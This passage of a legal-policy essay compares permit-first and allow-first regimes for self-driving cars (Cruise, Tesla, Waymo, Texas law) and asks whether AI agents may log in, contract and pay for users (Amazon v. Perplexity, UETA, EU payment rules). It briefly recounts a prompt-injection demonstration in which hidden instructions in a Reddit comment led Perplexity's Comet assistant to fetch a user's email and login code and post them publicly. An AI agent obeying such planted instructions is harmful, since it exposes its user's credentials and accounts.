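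The European evidence is also thin. Tesla gave RDW safety statistics that independent researchers told Reuters were misleading, but the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW replied that it had checked Tesla's data and run its own tests, but could not publish everything because manufacturers give it commercial secrets. It requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. In June it said that nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define "relevant". At the average American death rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so the Dutch record is far too short to support conclusions about fatal crashes. We can't rely on the American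 figures instead, since RDW warns that the European software is a different version.

Europe collected less crash data than the United States on older driver-assistance systems. ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements* notes that the EU had no crash reporting requirements for the supervised systems then on the market, so US requirements were stronger even after the United States loosened them in 2025.

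### Germany and Britain pass statutes

In June 2017, Germany changed its traffic law, which had not addressed self-driving cars, to let a car drive itself while the driver did something else, provided the driver could take over when asked. Nobody could buy such a car until May 2022, when Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot, which could drive in motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

The gap of almost five years came largely from type approval. The German statute admitted only systems that met international rules or had an exemption, and the UN had no rule for this kind of driving until January 2021. Until then, the lack of a technical rule in practice worked as a ban, even though the German parliament had permitted such systems. Mercedes obtained its approval in December 2021.

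Germany's statute on driverless cars took effect in July 2021, and the detailed regulations followed a year later. In November 2022 the authorities approved a system by Mercedes and Bosch that parks empty cars in a garage at Stuttgart airport. Driverless passenger services took longer. At the end of 2025, more than four years after the statute took effect, Volkswagen's self-driving minibuses in Hamburg still had a safety driver on board.

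Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but ministers still had to write the safety principles and the rules for certifying vehicles and licensing operators. They planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 they brought forward a permit scheme for small taxi and bus pilots to spring 2026. Even on that timetable, the first commercial rides without a driver would come about two years after the Act became law.

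Automated cars reached the public hardly any faster under Arizona's executive orders than under Germany's statute. Governor Ducey signed the first order in August 2015, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. In Germany, an automated car went on sale about five years after the 2017 law. In both places, the technology probably delayed deployment as much as the law did.

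### How much of the delay came from the law?

Judging by the dates above, the approval requirement itself probably delayed the software for Tesla's Dutch customers by about 18 months. For drivers in countries that are waiting for the EU vote, the delay is more than two years. The cause of the four years before testing began is less clear, because the closed list may have discouraged Tesla from applying, but the software was also immature.

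Funding also affects how quickly companies deploy robotaxis. Alphabet paid for Waymo's development for more than a decade before Waymo had much revenue, and no European developer had comparable backing. China requires permits for robotaxis, yet well-funded companies with the support of city governments already run more than a thousand there. Waymo has put more than half its fleet in California, which also requires permits.

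Weather also affects how quickly self-driving cars are deployed. Waymo started its service in sunny Phoenix. A camera-based system that struggles with glare and dust needs more proof before it drives through a Finnish winter, whatever the law requires. Politics also affected both sides of the Tesla comparison. Tesla put pressure on RDW, the Dutch regulator, and while its chief executive, Elon Musk, had a role in the American government, the American road safety agency reportedly dismissed staff who worked on self-driving cars.

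Europe also benefited from risks that Americans took, because American customers had used the software for years before RDW tested it. If the United States had required prior approval too, Tesla might have had a worse product to show RDW in 2024, or might have abandoned it. Comparing one strict place with one lenient place therefore makes strictness look less harmful than it would be if every country adopted it.

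### What waiting costs in lives

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known case against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They tested this in 500 possible futures, varying factors such as how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them. In some, it saved hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 years and more than half a million over 30.

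The reasoning is that a slightly safer car saves lives as it replaces human driving, and the miles it drives help its makers improve it. If automated cars drive a share *s* of all miles and have a death rate per mile lower than human drivers' by a fraction *r*, they save *D* × *s* × *r* lives a year, where *D* is the number of people who would die each year without them. Legis1, citing the Congressional Research Service, puts American road deaths in 2024 at an estimated 39,345.

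Waymo's roughly 3,500 cars, at 150 miles a day each, would drive about 0.006 percent of American miles. Even if they never killed anyone, they would prevent about two deaths a year at the average death rate. If automated cars drove half of all miles and halved the death rate on them, they would prevent about 9,800 a year. Holding back today's fleet for a year would therefore lead to about two more deaths, whereas a rule that delayed the whole spread of the technology by a year would eventually lead to nearly 10,000. Most of those deaths would come years later, and a country could avoid some of them by adopting a mature system quickly once it is ready. Estimates of the harm from delay differ so much mainly because people who give large figures assume that delay now means equal delay later.

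RAND's argument also assumes that someone knows the cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers. Demonstrating that would take billions of miles, far more than any company could drive before release, so a regulator who required a 10 percent improvement could not tell a car that met the requirement from one that was 10 percent worse than a human driver.

Waymo's crash record supports early release, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a city that keeps them out is probably accepting avoidable injuries. But the record also suggests that RAND posed too stark a choice. Waymo drove for years with people at the wheel before it carried the public without them, and its cars now appear to be much more than 10 percent safer than human drivers in most kinds of crash, so it did not need to release a barely better car to develop a good one.

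A legal default applies to every company, and Waymo's record is little evidence of how its competitors perform. Arizona's rules allowed Waymo to operate, but they also allowed Uber to operate in 2018. Nobody has published a comparison as careful as Waymo's for Tesla's supervised system. If that system prevents crashes, people died because Europe waited to allow it. Otherwise, the wait made driving somewhat less convenient and may have prevented some collisions.

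### Could an early disaster cost more time than it saves?

None of RAND's futures included a bad crash that turned the public against the technology. Suppose that early release brings a product forward by *T* years but adds a probability *p* of a disaster that sets it back by *L* years. If nothing else differs, early release gains time only when *T* is greater than *p* × *L*. For example, releasing two years early gains time if it adds a 20 percent risk of a five-year setback, which is an average delay of one year, but loses time if the risk is 50 percent, which is an average delay of two and a half years.

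There is some evidence of backlash after crashes. In spring 2018, after the Tempe crash, the American motoring association AAA found that 73 percent of drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63 percent a few months earlier. California suspended Cruise's permits after the company's 2023 crash in San Francisco. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis the following year, after spending more than $10 billion.

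Yet each setback mainly hurt the company responsible. Waymo launched its paid service around Phoenix nine months after Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, and grew quickly after Cruise's collapse. For cars, *L* has so far been short, which supports RAND's argument. Nuclear power is the usual counterexample, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island explains only part of the decline in reactor orders. American utilities all but stopped ordering reactors after the accident, but orders had already fallen sharply as costs rose.

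Car crashes are also common and usually kill one or two people at a time, which may be why the public forgives them sooner than a reactor accident. A fault that made thousands of cars fail the same way on the same day could be harder to forgive. A mild version of this happened in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco and many Waymo cars stopped in the road.

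## Which default leaves regulators with more power over companies?

Arizona did not require Uber to have a permit, but it stopped the company's testing eight days after the Tempe crash. California, which did require permits, took 22 days to suspend Cruise after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Officials can usually find a way to stop a company after a shocking crash under either default, so the default matters more before a crash and for faults that never cause one.

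Under default deny, the company needs approval, so it has to approach the regulator, provide information and answer questions, and it bears most of the losses from delay. Finland objected to how far Tesla's assisted driving system could exceed the speed limit, and allowed the system only after that margin had been reduced.

Under default allow, the regulator has to find the fault, often with data that only the company holds, and then gather enough evidence to satisfy a court. It also has to take away something that people already use and like. While NHTSA investigated Tesla's cameras, for example, customers kept driving with the system.

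### A rule that makes silence expensive

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a similar mechanism for contracts in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). When a contract doesn't cover some point, a court fills the gap with a default rule. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a rule that the better-informed party dislikes, which they called a penalty default, instead of following the usual advice to choose what most parties would have wanted. The better-informed party then has to raise the point to avoid the rule.

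Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and the carrier taking the shaft to be replaced was late. The millers sued for their lost profits and failed, because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill could not run without the shaft. Under that rule, a miller who wants to recover such losses has to tell the carrier about the risk beforehand, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care. If carriers had to pay for every loss, the miller could keep quiet and pay the ordinary price. Eric Posner has since disputed that contract law contains any true penalty defaults, but a licensing law can still push the better-informed party to disclose what it knows, whatever the drafters intended.

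The maker of a driverless car knows far more about the car's faults than any official does. Under default allow, the maker has little reason to share what it knows, while under default deny it has to share something to get permission.

The comparison with contracts has limits. A miller and a carrier can replace the default with one sentence in their contract, and will do so if both gain. A company needs an official's consent, and the people its product might hurt take no part in the bargain. The official must also have the power to consent. Waymo could have told New York City's officials everything about its cars and still not been allowed to run them without a driver, because only the legislature could lift the state's rule. Such a rule keeps driverless cars off the road but gives the company little reason to disclose more than its testing permit requires.

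It is harder to get companies to disclose bad news. A miller who tells the carrier that his mill is idle gets better protection in return, but a company that reports a fault to a regulator may be refused permission. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, showed how disclosure can still work if the regulator can check what companies report and treats every omission as a bad sign. The company with the best record will publish it. The next best must then publish too, or officials will assume its record is worse than it is, and so on down to the company with the most to hide. The argument fails if officials can't tell that anything is missing, as California's couldn't the day after the Cruise crash.

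### The footage that Cruise did not show

In the Cruise crash on the night of 2 October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. According to the suspension order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023), the robotaxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and reached 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

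The next day, Cruise's representatives met the department and the highway patrol and showed them video from the car. According to the order, the video ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned this from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless public service and driverless testing. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a person at the wheel.

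The permits gave the department several advantages. The crash happened under the permit for public service, but the department also suspended the testing permit, reasoning that the test cars might respond the same way. It set no end date, and Cruise had to show it had corrected the problems. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime.

Cruise said at first that it had shown officials the whole video. Lawyers it hired reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Staff had relied on the video to show that the car dragged the woman and had not told officials about it themselves. On this account, Cruise may not have set out to deceive the department. But one ground for suspension covered any "act or omission" that made testing an unreasonable risk,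 so the department did not have to prove intent.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, including in Texas and Arizona, which had not suspended it. It later paid about $2.1 million in fines ($1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in a federal criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities commission), a tiny fraction of what General Motors had spent on the company. The suspension was probably not the only reason General Motors gave up on robotaxis, but it hurt Cruise's business far more than the fines did.

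Default deny had not prevented the crash. In August 2023 the utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, had let Cruise expand in San Francisco over the city's objections. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked for safety requirements first. So in this case the power to withdraw permission mattered much more than the scrutiny before permission was granted.

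### Growing too big to ban

Cruise had about 950 cars when it stopped. A company with millions of customers would be harder to stop, and some companies plan for this. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) gives that name to any business for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Such companies often start in a legal grey area, try to grow "too big to ban", and mobilise their users for political support. Uber did all of this in New York. The paper also cites Tesla, whose plan to sell cars directly to drivers meant fighting state laws.

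The strategy of growing before regulators act relies on default allow, or at least on officials who hesitate. While they decide whether a rule applies, the company gains customers, and each new customer makes a ban harder to impose. People who depend on a service do lose something when it disappears, so the strategy is more than a trick. But users mostly know what the service does for them, while people it will harm, such as a pedestrian whom a faulty car will hit next year, don't yet know to write to the city council.

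### What Texas can now demand

Texas is an example of what a state can do once driverless cars are already on its roads. Its 2017 law let companies run the cars if they met federal law, carried recording devices and were registered in Texas, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of a later bill. Companies did not have to apply for anything.

In 2025 the Texas legislature changed the default for commercial use of driverless vehicles. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that since 28 May 2026 a company has needed state authorisation to carry passengers or goods with nobody driving. Private owners do not need authorisation. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, each day of operating without authorisation is a separate criminal offence.

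Authorisation is easy to get. The state "shall approve" any complete application, and there is no fee or expiry date. The company describes its vehicles and states that they are registered and insured and can obey traffic law, record data, meet federal standards and reach a safe stop if the system fails. It must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan telling firefighters, police and ambulance crews how to deal with its cars. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to robotaxis that had blocked emergency crews.

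The application includes no test results, mileage or crash history. In Ayres and Gertner's terms, Texas has set its default against the better-informed party, the company, but a company can get out of that default with a signature, so the state learns little that the company would rather keep private.

The power to take authorisation away is also limited. The department can suspend a company immediately for failing to keep its documents up to date, but must lift the suspension once it receives them. If the problem is safety, the procedure is much slower:

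- The department must find that a vehicle is not in safe condition and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury.
- It sends the company a notice with its evidence and a "reasonable period" to correct the problem.
- If the company corrects the problem and certifies that it has done so, it keeps its authorisation.
- Otherwise the department issues a decision. The company has 10 days to ask for a review and the department has 10 more to finish it, and only then does the suspension begin.
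- The company can then demand a hearing. If the state does not hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the company gets its authorisation back automatically.

Cruise would probably have fared better under the Texas rules. It updated its software in November 2023, about five weeks after the crash, so that its cars would stay put in similar circumstances. In Texas it could have certified this fix and perhaps kept its authorisation throughout. The Texas act also does not let the department suspend a company simply for misleading it about a crash.

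Still, the state now has a list of who is running driverless cars, a way for the public to complain and some power to impose restrictions, which is more than Arizona's officials had before the Tempe crash. These tools matter more because Texas cities are barred from regulating the cars and have patchy information about them. Austin publishes a dashboard of incidents, but Houston, where a Waymo tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way in March, told ABC13 Houston that it does not have one (*New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

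The timing fits Pollman and Barry's theory. When the requirement took effect, Waymo was already carrying passengers in several Texas cities, and a strict test would have taken a working service away from those passengers. But Texas politicians also like the industry, so they might have written a lenient law anyway.

### Arguing over Tesla's words

Tesla's system needed an attentive driver, so it fell outside California's permit rules, and the DMV had no driverless permit to suspend. But the DMV licensed Tesla to make and sell cars, and could discipline it under those licences for misleading advertising.

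The department began investigating in May 2021. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It filed a complaint in July 2022.

Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had never objected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla said it had relied on the department's "implicit approval" and that the state's advertising rules violated its right to free speech. A company could hardly claim implicit approval under default deny, where an agency's silence means it has not given permission. Under default allow, a company can use the years a regulator watched a product without objecting as evidence against the regulator.

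An administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024), and a five-day hearing took place in July 2025. The judge found that Tesla had been "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026) and proposed suspending both of its licences for 30 days.

California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports the department's final decision of 16 December, four years and seven months after the investigation began. The department accepted the findings but permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, and it gave the company 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Halting production would have hurt factory workers who had not misled anyone, which may be one reason the department chose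 a milder penalty.

The California DMV got Tesla to change what it called its system, but not how the system drove. Tesla avoided a suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla also asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the department's order, which it called "deeply flawed" (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026).

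Greater power over companies is good for the public only if officials use it well. The slow procedure protected Tesla against a mistaken regulator, because the department had to prove its case to a judge and Tesla could answer before it lost anything. Cruise had no hearing before its suspension, so it would have borne the consequences if the department had misjudged the danger.

### Where permits lose their force

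A company can avoid a permit requirement by moving, as Uber did when it trucked its cars to Arizona. The threat of moving is weaker if the regulator controls a market the company needs. Waymo has stayed in California, though the state's rules are much stricter than Texas's.

People can also ignore a permit requirement, as American drone photographers and small Indian investors did in large numbers. Regulators can't threaten to withdraw permits from people who never applied for them.

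Permit offices also need enough staff to read what companies send them. Otherwise reports go unread, as the FAA's drone reports did. Slow decisions can also help the applicant. In July 2026 Waymo was still waiting for a California agency to let it charge for rides in its new car, the Ojai. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reports that it was giving free rides in the car in the meantime. A company with Alphabet's money can use such a wait to win over riders, but a small competitor probably can't afford to.

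Regulators may also grow too close to the companies they license, or come to depend on them. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that the number of companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles with a driver has fallen to 36 from a peak of 58, and that only one or two hold permits to serve the public. Refusing one of those companies might leave the state with no driverless service, so a company can become too big to ban even when it needs a permit.

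Regulators and courts can still hurt a company that holds no permit. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis under federal law after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The company had not finished a fix, so it restricted where and when its cars could drive (Quartz, 2026). In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, more than 100 times what Cruise paid in fines, over a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman.

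But the Miami verdict came six years after the crash, and lawsuits work less well when each person loses only a little. Buyers paid Tesla $8,000 to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving, too little for most to sue alone. A federal appeals court broke up their class action because it found no proof that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

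Waymo's problems with freeway work zones allow a direct comparison between a recall and a permit. In June 2026 it filed a federal recall report saying its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times, and later that year it resumed freeway rides. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. Six days later the DMV barred its driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

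Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Waymo said the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, so there was no victim on whose behalf to sue. Texas officials could have acted against the same fault only if they found that serious injury was likely, and they would then have had to give Waymo time to fix the fault.

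## May an AI agent log in, buy and sign for its user under present law?

No government body issues permits for AI agents, so the legal default depends on what the agent is doing. Suppose the joinery's agent logs in to the timber merchant's website, agrees to the terms of sale and pays for plywood. American hacking law probably permits the login, though the merchant's terms may forbid it. Statutes from around 2000 let software agree to the sale. Paying with nobody present is fairly easy in the United States and hard in Europe.

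### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on logging in concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, can search Amazon's store from inside a customer's account and place orders. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself, so Amazon had trouble telling it from an ordinary shopper. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that bypassed the barrier within 24 hours.

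Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The customers had given permission but Amazon had refused it, and she held that Amazon's refusal probably decided the matter. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that brought a person's social networks together, and it used its members' Facebook accounts, with their consent, to promote itself to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet address, and Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the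 federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Power then needed permission from Facebook as well as from its members. The court compared Power to a man who has a friend's permission and key to open a safe deposit box, but who also needs the bank's permission to return because it threw him out for carrying a shotgun.

On that reasoning, an agent may log in until the website's owner objects, and then it may not.

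The order against Perplexity never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)), and set it aside on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to decide how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

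Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains the court's reasoning. To "access" a computer means to enter it, and the statute punishes "whoever" does so, meaning a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so the judges had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer had entered Amazon's computers. When a customer asks the Assistant to find a pair of shoes, it takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for moving around the site, and the customer's browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

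Power's systems, in contrast, caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a member's computer. The 2016 judges also assumed that Power accessed Facebook, and considered only whether it had authorisation.

The court had other reasons for its ruling. If the CFAA treated Perplexity's conduct as hacking, customers who told the Assistant to shop on Amazon might be guilty of helping, and the rule of lenity weighed against that reading. The evidence of harm was also weak, since Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price for a shopper.

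I think the result is sensible but the distinction is weak. The model that decides what to click runs on Perplexity's servers, and only the clicks come from the customer's machine. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides, so it could do the same task and OpenAI could be the one gaining access. The judges left open whether a company that controls its agent more closely, or whose servers contact the website directly, would be the one gaining access, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The joinery's agent resembles Comet if it runs on the office computer, but looks more like Power if it runs on its supplier's servers.

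### From hacking law to contract

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling covers only whether Perplexity should stop while the case continues, so Amazon can still try to prove different facts. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

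A website can win a contract claim even when its hacking claim fails. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ probably did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by copying public LinkedIn profiles. The trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

But hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's terms itself. In Amazon's store, the customers agreed to the conditions of use, and the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon remains free to enforce them. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks where this leaves Perplexity's users. In principle Amazon could close their accounts or sue them, but it has little reason to do either, since they are trying to buy from it.

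Amazon can also block an agent that it can recognise. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*; Constantin). Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. A customer who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

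By default, hacking law leans towards allowing an agent to log in for its user, at least in the western states and when the agent works through the user's own computer. Each website's owner can still forbid this by contract and try to block it by technical means.

### Does the user's permission carry over to the agent?

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes that courts presume an AI company inherits a user's right to enter a website when its agent follows that user's directions, regardless of where the software runs. To rebut the presumption, the website would have to show that the company had used a particular visit for its own ends, for instance by using a shopper's login to collect prices for its own product.

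Wu first argues from the law of agency, under which people may act through others within the limits of an assigned task. If a customer may enter the account, so may someone acting for the customer. Wu also relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the relevant part of the CFAA because the sergeant was entitled to use the database, even though department policy forbade that use. Wu reasons that Amazon's objection to the Assistant is a similar restriction on how an entitled person uses the system, because the customer's password still works and Amazon objects only to the customer's choice of software. Finally, Wu argues that a criminal law should give fair warning, and few users know whether their agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

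The argument for letting website owners veto AI agents begins with the fact that they own the servers and have to deal with whatever goes wrong on them. Amazon's petition to the Ninth Circuit describes website owners as "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" rogue actions by AI agents (quoted in MLex, 2026). In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser fetch a user's email address and a one-time login code and post them publicly. Neither Perplexity nor a user who asks for a summary of a page authorises that.

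Wu's test handles this kind of failure badly because it depends on whether an agent served the user or the AI company, and an agent that a stranger has hijacked, or that has gone wrong, serves neither. Wu would treat the agent's entry as authorised to the same extent as the user's own unless the website could link the visit to one of the company's purposes. That may be fair to a company facing a criminal statute that requires intent, but it would leave the website to recover its losses through contract and tort.

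One problem with the veto is that a website's owner may use it against competitors. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and its "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites. If an owner's objection were enough to turn a visit into hacking, those retailers could use the same argument against Amazon that Amazon is using against Perplexity. Wu also notes that nothing in the record shows Amazon closing the account of anyone who used Perplexity's Assistant, though Amazon's terms allow this.

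I think Wu is right about the CFAA, because a shop's preference about software is a poor basis for a federal crime. But the argument for the presumption is weaker when the agent hides what it is, because an owner who cannot recognise agents can't slow them down, ask for confirmation of a large order or warn customers about a compromised version. Wu treats the disguise as harmless because the Assistant was still doing what the customer asked. Amazon could have a right to know that a visitor is an agent without having a right to turn it away.

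### Signing

After logging in to the merchant's website, the joinery's agent orders fifty sheets of plywood. The website accepts the order automatically, and no human at either firm has read the terms. American law has long allowed a contract to be formed this way.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts independently, without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

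The drafters mostly had simple programs in mind, such as one that reorders stock when supplies run low. But the official comments on UETA predicted that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts read the definition to cover them. Congress similarly included aircraft "hereafter invented" in aviation law, but that broad definition brought drones under a ban, while UETA's validates what the software does.

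The word "agent" causes confusion because in law an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person under that person's control. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an argument by law professor Deborah DeMott, the sole reporter for the standard American summary of agency law, that AI agents do not qualify. An agent must be a person, owes the principal loyalty, and needs assets of its own because it can be liable for the harm it causes. Software has no legal capacity and owns nothing. DeMott therefore calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", however independently it works. The UETA comments likewise describe an electronic agent as its user's tool.

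This matters in practice when the software exceeds its instructions. Suppose the joinery tells a human buyer to spend no more than $2,000 and the buyer orders $20,000 of oak. The joinery may be able to refuse the oak if the merchant had no good reason to think the buyer had that authority. If an AI agent places the order and is only a tool, the joinery has in effect placed the order itself and has no disobedient agent to blame.

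UETA's rule for errors does not help the joinery either. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 and gets no chance to correct it, but the joinery's mistake came from its own program. The joinery would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, under which a court may cancel a contract if the other side knew or should have known of the error. An order for 50,000 sheets from a firm that buys 50 at a time would probably alert the merchant, but an order for 200 might not.

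Treating the software as a true agent could also be worse for the user because the law generally assumes that principals know whatever their agents know about the job. If the software had read ten years of email, the law could then treat the joinery's owner as knowing about every warning in it.

DeMott does think that courts could borrow one idea from agency law, apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent may act for someone. Mik doubts that they need it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for it. Mik's point is convincing for a company's own chatbot, but less clearly so for the joinery's agent, which the merchant may well think of as a buyer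 with a budget.

DeMott's argument does not defeat Wu's, because in Wu's account the user delegates authority to the AI company, not to its software. It does raise the question of whether AI companies are their users' agents. A legal agent must put the principal's interests first, which is more than software companies usually promise their customers.

### Paying

An unattended agent has the most trouble in the European Union when it tries to pay. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, requires "strong customer authentication" when a payer starts an electronic payment. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For payments made at a distance, the proof must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, and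 the payer must be able to see both. If the joinery's owner approves €400 for the timber merchant, the agent can't use that approval to pay €450 or to pay the electrician.

The rule was aimed at thieves who steal passwords or change the payee at the last moment. It also keeps machines out without mentioning them, as does New York's rule about keeping a hand on the steering wheel. An agent could get around it by using the user's password and reading the codes sent to the user's phone, but the directive requires customers to keep such credentials safe.

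Banks may skip the check in some cases, including online payments of up to €30, within cumulative limits, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. A customer can also ask the bank to list a payee as trusted, and businesses can use dedicated payment systems that their regulator considers secure. So the joinery's agent might pay its regular suppliers without help, as long as the owner has approved each one once. The owner would still have to approve a new supplier, which is when a forged invoice is most likely to appear. The European rule, with its exemptions, does not seem bad for a firm of this size.

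These exemptions are optional, and banks have reason to be careful with them because the customer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank did not require strong authentication. Payment companies therefore look for ways to have the customer authenticate once, in advance. In a "merchant-initiated transaction", the customer approves a mandate with full authentication and the seller later collects the money under it. This suits subscriptions better than an agent that compares five shops and picks one, because the seller has to be known when the customer approves the mandate.

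In March 2026 the bank Santander and the card network Mastercard announced that an AI agent had made a live payment in Europe within preset limits. The EU's institutions had provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace the payment services directive, but the regulation keeps strong authentication and will take time to apply.

The United States has no general law like this. A shop may charge a saved card without asking the customer to prove anything, so an agent can pay without a law expressly allowing it. The difficulty is deciding who bears the loss from a wrong payment. Under the federal rules for consumer bank accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" started it without actual authority. The definition excludes transfers started by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or passcode, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting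 that person's transfers.

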